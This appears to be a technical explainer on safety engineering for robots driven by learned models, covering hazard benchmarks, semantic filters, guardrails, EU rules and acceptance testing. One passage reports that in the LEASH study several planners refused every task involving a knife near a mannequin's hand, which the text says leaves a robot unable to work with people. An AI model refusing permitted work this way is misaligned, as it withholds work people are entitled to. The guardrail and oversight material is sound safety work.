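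Sermanet and colleagues started from 338,265 injury cases recorded in 2023. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, turned reports into scenes told by the injured person or someone nearby, such as a parent. It then wrote instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man slices carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The model under test must classify the instruction as undesirable or not.

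A language model made some questions harder by adding details intended to reverse the correct answer. One question is whether it is safer to mow a steep, slippery slope from side to side or up and down. In the harder version, the mower has excellent traction and protection against rolling over, but also a known defect.

For another part of the benchmark, image software added dangerous objects or vulnerable people to ordinary scenes from homes and offices. One edited picture shows a chainsaw on a table. Grasping it to cut off a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing away dinner, so judging the action requires knowing the robot's job as well as recognising the chainsaw.

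Many of these automatically generated questions had the opposite weakness, because a model could answer them without the picture. Sermanet and colleagues therefore wrote a smaller set by hand whose answers depend on the picture. The set includes a pair of instructions, one to place paper under an object and the other to place a finger under it.

The best result on the benchmark was 84.3% agreement with human judgements. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since people differ about what is desirable, but 84.3% is far below the reliability that engineers expect of a protective stop.

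In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) extended the method to video with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenes and 287 generated videos, along with 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. Five people labelled each written scene and each video, and the researchers removed items on which the labellers disagreed too much.

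In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. Predicting whether an action would increase, reduce, eliminate or not change the risk was harder, and the best score was 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate.

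Models also had to identify the last moment in each video when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, so an error this large could make an intervention too late.

Newer models still make many mistakes on a different benchmark. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 single situations and 540 longer sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a complete decision accuracy of 56.1% on the single situations and 61.5% on the sequences. Integrators therefore can't assume that the current best model will reliably recognise a physical hazard and respond correctly. Because the tasks differ from those in ASIMOV-2.0, the scores don't show whether models have improved.

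Injury reports are a better starting point than imagination alone, but they leave out accidents that only damage property, such as a ruined laptop. They also describe mistakes made by people, and a robot may make different ones. Someone who has just filled a bucket with ammonia usually remembers it, but a robot that keeps no record of its earlier actions may treat the liquid as water.

### Applying the test to published scenarios

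The table applies the threshold test to 12 scenarios and rules from the two ASIMOV papers. Neither paper uses this test, so the verdicts are not the researchers' own. Other engineers might reasonably classify some borderline cases differently.

| Scenario or rule | Can a fixed threshold separate safe from dangerous? |
|---|---|
| Crushing rubbish with the gripper while a child stands close | Yes, by distance |
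| Swinging the arm fast near a person | Yes, by speed and distance |
| Lifting an object that weighs more than 20 kg | Yes, by force |
| Moving outside the permitted workspace | Yes, by position |
| Carrying a wine glass upright | Partly; a tilt limit works until someone asks the robot to pour |
| Putting a soft toy on a hot stove | Partly; a keep-out zone works if the stove stays in place and the robot never cooks |
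| Pointing a knife at a person | No; a spoon can produce the same measurements |
| Picking up a chainsaw during demolition or after dinner | No; the job decides |
| Handing hot coffee to a child | No; a temperature sensor detects the heat but not who receives the cup |
| Leaving the kitchen with the stove on | No; the robot drives away in the same manner when the stove is off |
| Leaving a mopped corridor without a warning sign | No; the robot has failed to act |
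| Doing nothing while a child has someone else's pill in their mouth | No; the robot has failed to act |

Four scenarios pass, two pass partly and six fail. These counts don't estimate how often each kind of hazard occurs, because the scenarios were deliberately varied and a real robot might move near people far more often than it encounters a chainsaw.

Sorting hazards by whether distance, speed or force reveals them helps in deciding what to leave to the learned model. In ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, a model must point to the objects in a picture that a robot with certain limits may handle. Depending on the model, at least one forbidden object was chosen in 38.6% to 75% of cases. If the limit concerns weight, the robot can measure the force as it starts to lift and put the object down if it is too heavy. The benchmark also includes rules about fragile objects and corrosive-substance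 labels, which a force sensor can't check, so the robot needs another source of information for those.

### How much danger remains

The coverage of a safety layer, written c, is the share of hazardous actions that its sensors could detect if everything worked as specified. The layer may still fail to stop one of these actions, for example because of a stuck output. If p is the probability of such a failure when the layer has to act, the share of hazardous actions that it doesn't stop is

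remaining share = (1 − c) + c·p

The term 1 − c covers the actions that the sensors can't detect, and c·p covers the detectable actions that the layer failed to stop.

Suppose a learned model attempts 10,000 hazardous actions and the layer covers 60% of them. The other 4,000 proceed regardless of hardware quality. If p is 10⁻³, the layer also fails to stop about 6 of the 6,000 it covers, so 4,006 proceed in total, or 0.4006 of all hazardous actions. Better hardware might reduce p to 10⁻⁵, which would lower the 6 failures to 0.06 and the total share to 0.400006.

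| Coverage | Remaining share at p = 10⁻³ | Remaining share at p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4006 | 0.400006 |
| 90% | 0.1009 | 0.100009 |
| 99% | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |
| 99.9% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |

At 60% coverage, making the hardware 100 times more reliable cuts the remaining share by 0.15%. Raising coverage to 61% would cut it by 2.5%, about 17 times as much. Undetectable hazards account for most of the remaining share whenever coverage c is below 1 / (1 + p), which is about 99.9% for p = 10⁻³.

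The protective stop still needs to be reliable, so this doesn't justify a cheaper one that fails more often. At a p of 0.1, it would fail to stop 600 of the 6,000 hazardous actions it covers, and many of those could be collisions with people. The formula shows that once the stop is reliable, a higher performance level can't make up for hazards outside its coverage.

The 60% figure is an illustration, and actual coverage depends on the robot's job. An arm behind a fence that moves tissue boxes might have coverage close to 100%, while a kitchen robot's could be far below 60%. Detection gaps also reduce coverage, even for collisions. If a sensor isn't specified to detect someone in a fur coat, a collision with that person counts toward the uncovered share, 1 − c.

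To estimate coverage, an integrator could collect hazardous actions that the learned model proposes in simulation and apply the threshold test to each. If the layer covered 120 of 200 actions, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. This estimate would hold only for the tasks and surroundings in the simulation.

Counting every action equally can also make the safety layer look worse than it is. Suppose the 60% of actions it covers would cause 95% of the total harm, because they include crushing and heavy blows, while most of the others would only spill or break something. At p = 10⁻³, the remaining share of harm would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³, or about 5%. An assessor should therefore calculate the remaining share both by number of actions and by severity.

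### Would a small, slow and weak robot be safe enough?

One objection to worrying about semantic hazards is that a small, slow and weak robot in a restricted space can't do much harm. A Class I industrial robot, for example, is limited to 50 N and 250 mm/s. Sinha and colleagues similarly recommend soft materials and mechanically safe designs because these reduce the harm from control failures that no software can fully prevent. If the remaining accidents are mostly spilled drinks and broken plates, a complicated semantic safeguard may cost more than the damage it prevents.

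The matched pairs show which parts of this argument hold.

| Pair | Effect of lower speed and force | Effect of a restricted space |
|---|---|---|
| Water over a sink or a laptop | Fewer spills, but one cup can still ruin the laptop | Works if electronics stay outside |
| Cup or knife handed over | More time to pull away and probably shallower cuts | Works if knives stay out of reach |
| Bleach added to water or ammonia | Almost none | Works if one of the chemicals stays outside, but a small room concentrates any gas |
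| Food for an adult, an infant or someone with an allergy | None | Works if the robot serves only people who can safely eat everything within its reach |

Capping a robot's speed and force limits the energy it can deliver, but in many semantic hazards the harm comes from another source. Lifting a 1 kg blanket half a metre takes about 5 J, but if the blanket lands on a 1.5 kW heater, the heater supplies 90,000 J every minute. A peanut weighs about a gram, so any useful robot is strong enough to serve one to someone with a peanut allergy.

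A slow robot gives people more time to intervene, so someone watching could move the laptop before the cup reaches it. This doesn't help if nobody is watching or if the harm begins after the robot has left.

The claim that most accidents would be minor is hard to check. In ASIMOV-2.0, human raters judged the likely injury moderate or severe in 281 of the 319 written scenes. But those scenes come from emergency departments, which rarely treat trivial accidents, so they can't show how common serious injuries are among all household accidents.

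Restricting the space is the stronger part of the objection, since it can help with all four pairs. It works because someone has decided which objects and people may be inside, as an integrator does for a factory cell. A weak robot that moves tissue boxes along a closed aisle may need only the conventional safety layer. In a home, the contents of the space change with every shopping trip and visitor, so somebody has to keep checking them. An assessor of a small household robot may therefore learn more by checking which cupboards it can open than by checking its force rating.

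## Adding object meaning to the safety layer

Some semantic hazards become measurable if an engineer attaches a switch, tag or sensor to the object or its storage place. The safety controller can then apply a fixed rule to the signal, so no part of the system has to recognise the object. For other hazards, researchers use a learned model to label the scene and convert each label into a limit on the robot's movement.

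### Measures that need no learned model

A tool changer lets an arm swap tools. If each tool's plug connects a different pattern of pins, the safety controller can identify the tool and apply the right limits. It might require speed and separation monitoring (SSM) for a knife but allow a sponge to touch people.

The pattern should also reveal wiring faults. If every tool connects exactly two of four pins, there are six valid codes. A broken wire leaves one live pin and a short circuit adds a third, so neither fault alone can make a knife register as a sponge. The code doesn't help if an ordinary gripper picks up a knife from the counter, so the knives have to stay in coded holders.

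Locks can keep two chemicals apart. If the bleach and ammonia cupboards share one key, and each lock holds the key while its door is open, only one cupboard can be open at a time. However, bleach stays in the bucket after its bottle is put away, so the lock should release the key only if the bucket is on a scale and at its empty weight.

A stove interlock can keep the robot out of the space above the hob while the hob is hot, and cut power to the stove when the robot leaves the kitchen. The interlock needs a temperature sensor in the hob, because a hotplate someone has just switched off draws no current but can still melt a soft toy.

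An infrared thermometer on the gripper would avoid wiring every appliance, but it can badly underestimate the temperature of shiny metal. Suppose a polished pan at 200°C radiates only 10% as much heat as a black surface, and the thermometer is set for 95%. In a room at 20°C, the thermometer would read about 57°C, by a simple radiation model. A contact thermometer in the gripper's fingers avoids this error.

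Gas sensors respond only after a dangerous mixture has released gas, and stopping the robot doesn't stop the reaction. The sensor should therefore also switch on a fan. In a 30 m³ room with a fan that moves 300 m³ an hour, the concentration takes 6 minutes to fall to 37% of its peak and 18 minutes to fall to 5%. This assumes the air mixes evenly and no more gas forms.

| Measure | Semantic hazard | Condition to check | Flexibility lost |
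|---|---|---|---|
| Coded tool changer | A knife instead of a sponge | Pin pattern | Using tools without a coded holder |
| Shared cupboard key | Bleach mixed with ammonia | Open doors; weight of the bucket | Leaving one chemical out while using the other |
| Stove interlock | A soft toy on a hot stove; a stove left on | Hob temperature; robot's position | Cooking, including unattended simmering |
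| Gas sensor and fan | Toxic gas from a mixture | Gas concentration | Using products that trigger false alarms |
| Contact thermometer | Hot coffee handed to a child | Object's temperature | Serving hot drinks to adults |
| Tags on meals and wristbands | Peanuts for someone with an allergy | Matching tag numbers | Serving food without a tag |
| Switch in the warning sign's dock | A mopped floor without a sign | Sign removed before the mop's pump starts | Mopping up a small spill quickly |
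| Restricted tools and workspace | Any hazard from an excluded object | Robot's position; contents of the space | Every task that needs the object |

The conditions are easier to measure than the hazards, but a condition can be met while the hazard remains. An empty dock shows that the robot took the warning sign, but the sign might be in a cupboard. A matching wristband protects a patient only if the kitchen labelled the meal correctly.

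Each measure the risk assessment relies on is a safety function and needs a performance level (PL), which ordinary tags and household gas alarms usually don't have. These measures suit hospitals and laboratories, where staff already label and lock away dangerous items, but in a home somebody would have to tag every new purchase.

### How a label becomes a limit on movement

A semantic filter usually starts with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The model identifies a risky object or relation, such as "cup above laptop". An image detector then finds the laptop, and a depth camera measures its position. The software uses these data to build a forbidden region above the laptop.

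A control barrier function keeps the robot out of this region while changing its commands as little as possible. Let h be the distance from the cup to the edge of the region, so that h is zero at the edge and negative inside. Of all the possible commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned model's command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

The constant k determines how early the filter intervenes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use a value of 10 per second.

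Suppose an arm moves the cup straight towards the region at 0.2 m/s. Its approach speed v is the rate at which h shrinks, so the rule becomes v ≤ 10h. At 5 cm from the region, the limit is 0.5 m/s and the filter changes nothing. At 2 cm, the limit equals the arm's speed. At 1 cm, the arm may approach at only 0.1 m/s, and at the edge it may not approach at all, though it can always move away.

This guarantee holds only if the arm can decelerate at the rate the rule requires, k × v. At 0.2 m/s, that is 2 m/s², which is within the 2.5 m/s² limit of the arm in the earlier stopping example. At 1.0 m/s, it is 10 m/s², four times that arm's limit. Lowering k to 2.5 would bring the required deceleration within the limit, but the filter would start to slow the arm 40 cm from the region instead of 10 cm.

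The controller also has to update often enough. At 20 updates a second, a k of 10 lets the arm cover at most half of the remaining distance before the next update. With a k of 30, the arm could cover one and a half times that distance and end up inside the region. At this update rate, k must not exceed 20.

### How well semantic filters work

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed an early filter of this kind in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. According to Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, the filter uses vision models to label the objects in the scene and a language model to infer unsafe relations from the labels. It turns these relations into rounded forbidden regions and enforces them with a control barrier function. Because the language model receives only the labels,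 it may lack visual details such as whether a cup is full.

Hu and colleagues built a filter called AEGIS for vision-language-action models, which convert images and instructions directly into robot movements. A separate vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. AEGIS encloses this object and the gripper in ellipsoids and uses a control barrier function to keep the two apart. The filter's calculation takes about 0.36 ms.

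They tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, and counted a collision whenever an obstacle moved.

| System | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

AEGIS also raised the completion rate, because knocked-over obstacles often blocked the task. The improvement is large, but the robot still hit something in 22% of episodes. The test covered only ordinary collisions with objects, so it is weak evidence about hazards such as spills, chemicals or allergies.

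Sosa Guzmán and colleagues address such hazards more directly with a vision-language model that either rejects a task, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, or identifies two objects and a relation between them to avoid. To keep a cup from passing over a laptop, the software extends the laptop's measured shape upwards into a pillar and blurs its edges to create a smooth risk field. A function similar to a control barrier then steers the cup around the pillar.

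The filter checks the corners and faces of a box around the held object, so it can account for a long handle that the camera has captured. But it builds the field from a single image taken at the start, so if someone moves the laptop while the arm is moving, the forbidden region stays where the laptop was.

In simulation, the arm using the image-based version completed the task without entering a hazardous region in 80% of runs past a plant, 60% past a laptop and 58% with a dripping steak. The rates were 0%, 10% and 0% with ordinary obstacle avoidance, and 0%, 7% and 0% with a version that gave the model a text description instead of the image. The text version was inspired by Brunke and colleagues but isn't a direct test of their original system. On a real arm, the image-based version succeeded in all five laptop runs and four of five steak runs.

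The share of hazards missed depended heavily on the vision-language model. Adding the structured list of relations reduced GPT-4o's misses from 25% to 7.5% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.7% to 23.6%. GPT-6 missed 3.8% with the list. An integrator who changes the model should therefore repeat the whole test, even if the new model is generally more capable.

*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* treats risk as a penalty that the planner weighs against other goals, such as a short path. For each pair of objects, a language model rates the risk in each of six directions and sets a distance over which the risk fades. The software also measures the shortest open path between the two objects, so a shelf between a laptop and water carried above it lowers the calculated risk.

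In simulation, this planner reduced the average risk along the path near fragile objects from 0.65 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the path became almost twice as long. Near the laptop, the average fell only from 0.58 to 0.41, and the highest risk was still 0.69. The planner's penalty for risk discourages dangerous paths but can't rule them out. The simulation supplied the correct object labels, so these results don't include recognition errors.

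### Reviewing each action before it happens

Geometric regions can't represent every semantic hazard. For example, serving peanuts may be unsafe wherever the robot puts the plate. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small, fast decision model to score the safety of a proposed action from camera images, a written policy and the recent history. It checks the task before planning, each action before it starts, and each gripper opening or pour before it happens.

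They tested it on RoboRisk, their benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is carrying a dumbbell towards it. In another, the user asks for a pan, and the robot has information that the pan has just been on the heat. Harm includes dangerous situations that haven't yet caused damage, such as carrying a drink over a laptop without spilling it.

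| Planner | Harm in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harm on the physical robot, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% → 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% → 38.5% |

The reductions in simulation are substantial, but some of the effect may come from giving the planner better instructions. LEASH gives the planner the same 13 safety rules as the decision model, whereas the planners without LEASH received none. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules and the checks separately. In their logs, the check on the task blocked about half of the unsafe goals, and the planners, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused the rest.

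The physical results are less certain because each planner had only 13 runs with LEASH, and a planner that causes no harm in 13 runs could still have a true harm rate of about 20%. The four planners that caused no harm also completed neither of the two tasks that involved a knife near a mannequin's hand. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started moving at once. Their refusals prevented harm, but a robot that refuses such tasks can't work alongside people.

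Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is too slow for a protective stop because a person can walk 2.4 to 3.2 m in that time. In simulated tasks with a sudden event, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 9 of 45 runs with LEASH and 8 of 45 without it.

### A correct proof with a wrong label

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the model names the right object and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. In the episodes they plotted, the calculated distance h never fell below zero. Even so, AEGIS had collisions in 22% of all episodes. The researchers attribute these mainly to wrong labels, inaccurate positions and ellipsoids that were too small. Some collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter didn't monitor.

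AEGIS can make an object's ellipsoid too small because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements. If the points are spread evenly along a thin, 30 cm rod, this cuts 3 cm off each end. Even if the control barrier function worked perfectly, it would protect only the middle 24 cm, and the gripper could hit the ends.

If the vision-language model labels a milk carton as the main obstacle, a wine bottle beside it gets no protection. The dependency audit described earlier should therefore include the source of the labels as well as the computer that runs the filter.

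Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence. In the study of directional risks, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba matched human ratings on 27 to 29 of 30 object pairs, but all three got the same pair wrong. In LEASH, the planner and the decision model also use the same cameras and written rules, so both may miss a hazard that the rules omit.

The earlier coverage formula shows how much this matters. If m is the share of otherwise undetectable hazardous actions that the semantic filter misses, the remaining share becomes

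remaining share = (1 − c) × m + c × p

With a coverage c of 60% and a failure probability p of 10⁻³, a filter with a miss rate m of 7.5% on these actions reduces the remaining share from 40% to 3.1%. But m has to be measured on cases where the planner has already made a mistake. If the filter misses half of those because it makes similar mistakes, the remaining share is 20%.

### The case for separate guardrails

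In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need separate safety modules for different kinds of failure. One module would reject plans that are inappropriate in context, and another would limit movement commands just before they reach the motors. The upstream model couldn't bypass either module, and engineers could test and replace each one without retraining the whole system.

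The main argument for combining these methods is that each has a gap that another can fill. A control barrier function can keep an arm away from a laptop, but only if something has identified the laptop as a hazard. A language model can identify the hazard but is too slow to prevent a sudden collision.

Some researchers would rather build safety into the model itself, and the LEASH results give this view some support. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna with LEASH caused harm more often (12.7%) than GPT-6 Astra without it (11.2%), so choosing a better planner helped slightly more than adding checks to a weak one. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but reply that it provides nothing to block a dangerous command when the model fails.

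Kim and colleagues acknowledge two problems with their proposal. Guardrails based on large models may share training data with the planner, so the two may fail together. The guardrails also take time to run, so Kim and colleagues suggest tightening the movement limits until the guardrail returns a result.

Several strict modules can also leave a robot with few tasks it can do, for example if one rejects every plan involving a knife near a person and another doubles every required distance. Kim and colleagues propose that the modules coordinate. In their example, a child enters the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. The semantic module increases the required distance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot takes another route instead of stopping while holding the pan.

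This is a sensible use of a label, but the distances are only illustrative. The arm in the earlier SSM example needed 2.18 m of separation, so the semantic distance should only add to what SSM requires.

Kim and colleagues make a good case for combining methods, but their stronger claim, that modular guardrails are necessary, is unproven. They illustrate it with hypothetical examples and don't compare a modular robot with an equally capable one that has safety built into its model. Integrators have a stronger, practical reason to use modular guardrails. A separate limit can have its own test and performance level, whereas nobody can currently assign a performance level to the behaviour of a large planner.

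### Letting a label tighten limits but not relax them

A learned label can make the robot more or less cautious, and a mistake has very different consequences in each case. If the robot may make only movements that both the non-learned safety layer and the semantic filter permit, a wrong label can remove the filter's extra protection but can't cause a movement that the non-learned layer forbids.

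The opposite arrangement lets the label override C. For example, if a chair enters the protective field and the robot stops, the robot can resume once a camera model classifies the chair as not a person. In the earlier example of 40 false stops an hour, this could save up to 20 minutes an hour.

But if five people an hour also enter the field, and the model mistakes one in 1,000 for an object, the robot would wrongly resume near a person about 0.005 times an hour, or once every 200 hours. Not every such error would injure someone, and PFH doesn't normally include recognition errors. Still, the rate is 5,000 times the upper limit for PL d, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

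For the rate to fall to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the model could mistake at most one person in five million. By the rule of thumb from the sensor tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million trials without a mistake. A safer way to save time is to let the model plan a route that keeps the chair out of the protective field, so the robot doesn't have to stop.

Some researchers have tried letting a label reduce the distance a robot must keep from an object, but only briefly. As the label gets older, the required distance grows again until a new label arrives. This limits the harm from outdated labels, which matters because a person can walk 0.8 m in half a second. It doesn't help if the new label is also wrong, so the minimum distance must still be safe for a person.

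Even a label that only tightens limits can create a hazard. If the filter steers a cup around a laptop, it may move the arm closer to a person on the other side. The certified protective stop therefore has to act after the filter and check the movement the robot will actually make.

Two limits can also conflict. An arm holding a hot pan might have a child on one side and a laptop on the other, with no permitted path between them. Freezing would keep the pan near the child. The integrator should decide in advance that keeping away from people takes priority over protecting property, and give the robot a fallback, such as slowly lowering the pan onto the nearest clear surface.

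For each limit, the integrator also has to decide whether raising or lowering it is more cautious. A lower speed is usually safer, but a tighter grip is safer for a glass bottle and more dangerous for a trapped finger. A label shouldn't change such a limit without a separate assessment of both cases.

### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" to involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country, in the assessment. This applies even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard.

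The rule applies to components that ensure a safety function. A learning system that determines whether a robot may resume after a protective stop would clearly ensure one. A filter that only tightens limits is harder to classify. It probably performs a safety function if the risk assessment relies on it to make knife handovers acceptably safe, but if the robot is already acceptably safe without it, the manufacturer can argue that it does not.

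It is also unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers the many networks that stop learning before sale. A manufacturer who thinks such a network falls outside the rule should discuss this with a notified body before finalising the design.

The regulation also requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct them at any time. If software performs the safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. The defined-task requirement may be the hardest to meet for a robot that accepts open-ended instructions.

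ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI outside it. A camera model that authorises a restart is within the safety function. A learned planner on a robot with a separate, conventional protective stop is outside it, but the planner can still affect safety, for example by causing more frequent stops.

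The report also groups AI technologies by how well existing methods can show that they are safe. A general-purpose vision-language model probably belongs in the most difficult group, for which no known set of methods is sufficient. TR 5469 doesn't provide a formula for converting a model's error rate into a performance level. As a technical report, it gives only guidance. ISO and IEC have been developing requirements in a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and a manufacturer should check its current status before relying on it.

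## Testing the whole robot and keeping the protection in place

A robot can have a certified scanner, a correctly calculated protective field and a separate safety controller, and still be dangerous because someone connected them wrongly. An acceptance test checks the complete robot before people work near it. The tester should assume that the learned model may issue any command its interface allows, because nobody can predict which ones it will issue.

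### Replacing the model with a worst-case script

The simplest way to apply this assumption is to disconnect the model and let a short program send commands in its place. The program drives the arm at full speed towards the edge of its workspace, reverses it during braking, sends impossible joint angles, floods the controller with messages and tries to change the safety settings. A real model might do some of these things once in a million commands, so waiting for them would take too long.

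Nobody should stand near the robot during these tests. A test cylinder on a motorised cart can stand in for a person and approach the robot at 1.6 m/s. A humanoid needs a slack overhead line to catch it if it falls.

| Test | Result needed to pass | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger every stop and limit at full speed, full reach and rated payload | Time, distance, speed and force stay within the values in the risk assessment | The calculations hold in the worst planned conditions |
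| Inject one fault at a time, such as a short-circuited output wire | The function still works or the robot stops, and the fault blocks a restart | That fault alone doesn't defeat the function |
| Cut, delay and corrupt the messages on each connection | The robot stays within its limits or stops within the specified time | The function tolerates those errors on that connection |
| Freeze the main computer during a movement, then trigger each stop | The robot stops within the distance in the risk assessment | The stop works without the main computer |
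| Repeat the first test with unfamiliar objects in the gripper | The robot stops before any part of the object reaches the test cylinder | The limits hold for those objects |

In the earlier speed and separation example, the robot had 0.55 s and 0.35 m to stop after the sensor detected a person. Suppose it takes 0.62 s and 0.41 m in the test at rated payload. The robot travels 6 cm too far, and a walking person covers another 11 cm in the extra time, so the protective field is 17 cm too short.

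In a fault test on a two-channel design, the tester also has to check whether the safety controller detected the fault. If one channel has failed and the robot keeps running without a fault message, only the other channel still protects people. A design with 40 possible single faults needs 40 tests, but it has 780 possible pairs of faults. Testing every pair is rarely practical, so the design has to detect the first fault before a second one occurs.

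Unplugging a network cable tests only the response to lost messages. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 also requires countermeasures against corrupted messages, delayed messages and messages that pass for genuine ones. A tester can check the last of these countermeasures by recording a valid "field clear" message and replaying it while the test cylinder is in the field. The safety controller should reject the message because it is out of date.

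Freezing the main computer is a harder test than switching it off. Losing power removes the "go" signal, but a frozen computer may leave its outputs switched on. If the arm then relies on a backup timer to stop it, the tester should include the distance it travels during the timer's delay in the stopping distance.

Someone outside the design team should choose the unfamiliar objects, because the designers may pick only objects they have already considered. A useful set includes a broom, a pan at the rated payload and a box large enough to hide the test cylinder from the sensor. The tester can also stage semantic hazards safely, for example with a blunt dummy knife or coloured water instead of chemicals. The non-learned safety layer will probably not react to either, so the acceptance record should list such hazards as not covered.

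### How many trials support a claimed failure rate

The rule of thumb from the sensor tests comes from a short calculation. Suppose a protective stop fails in a share p of trials, and each trial is independent. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a run without failures would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were p:

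(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Duration at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Half an hour |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks, day and night |

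If one trial fails, the same claim needs about 4.7/p trials in total, or 4,700 for a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the engineers then repair the cause, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested the robot without the repair.

Repeating a test until it succeeds makes the result misleading. A stop that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a team runs ten such series and reports only the best, it has about a 40% chance of reporting a series with no failures. The record therefore has to include the failed series.

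The trials also have to cover the conditions in which the robot will work. If a tester runs 300 trials without a failure, spread evenly over ten conditions, each condition gets only 30. The stop could still fail almost 10% of the time in one of those conditions, such as when the person wears a dark coat.

Testing can't normally confirm a performance level (PL). A single robot would have to run for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such failures (PFH) is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take nine months, provided someone noticed every failure. Engineers therefore calculate the PFH from component data. They use acceptance trials to look for mistakes that the calculation doesn't cover, such as crossed wires or a protective field on the wrong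 side of the robot.

### Which changes call for a new test

The risk assessment already has to cover changes to the application and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, reinstallation. The integrator can therefore use it to decide in advance which test each change will trigger.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Miss rate of a semantic filter; estimated coverage; number of stops an hour | Tests of semantic safeguards; a supervised trial period |
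| New gripper | Reach, payload and contact area | Stopping and force measurements; calculation of the protective field |
| New object class | Assumed length, weight, sharpness and contents | Hazard analysis; tests with the longest and heaviest examples |
| Moved scanner | Height and angle of the scan plane; exclusion zones | Detection tests along the whole edge of the field |

The scripted test results still hold after a model update if the update leaves the interface, the safety settings and the safety layer's software unchanged, because no model took part in those tests and the script already sent the worst commands. This saves a lot of work if the developer releases a new model every month. The results no longer hold if the update raises the maximum speed that the interface accepts or lets the model control another device.

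Hazards that the safety layer doesn't cover depend on the model's behaviour, so the integrator has to test for them again after every update. A new model may also cause more protective stops, which wear out the brakes faster. If the model runs on a supplier's server, it can change without anyone touching the robot. The integrator should therefore either have a contract that keeps the model version fixed or set up the robot so that it won't start with an unknown version.

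Small mechanical changes can matter more than they seem to. In the example of the arm with a 2.98 m zone, a gripper that is 10 cm longer requires the zone to grow by 14 cm, even if it weighs no more than the old one, because its tip also moves faster.

A knock that tilts a scanner by 3° can cause false stops or leave a gap in detection. If a scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor tilts down, its beam hits the floor after 3.8 m, so a 4 m protective field always seems occupied. If it tilts up, the beam is 41 cm high at 4 m and could pass over someone lying on the floor.

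A new object doesn't need its own stopping test if it is shorter and lighter than the objects already tested. For example, an umbrella that is 0.8 m long and weighs 0.5 kg is within the limits set by tests with a 1.2 m broom and a 5 kg pan. Each new object still needs a hazard review, because a lighter object can be sharp, hot or poisonous.

### Checksums and validation records

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 had no specific rules for configuring safety functions in software. The 2025 edition adds such rules and lists checksums and identifiers as ways to verify the settings. An identifier can show, for example, that a settings file belongs to a particular robot.

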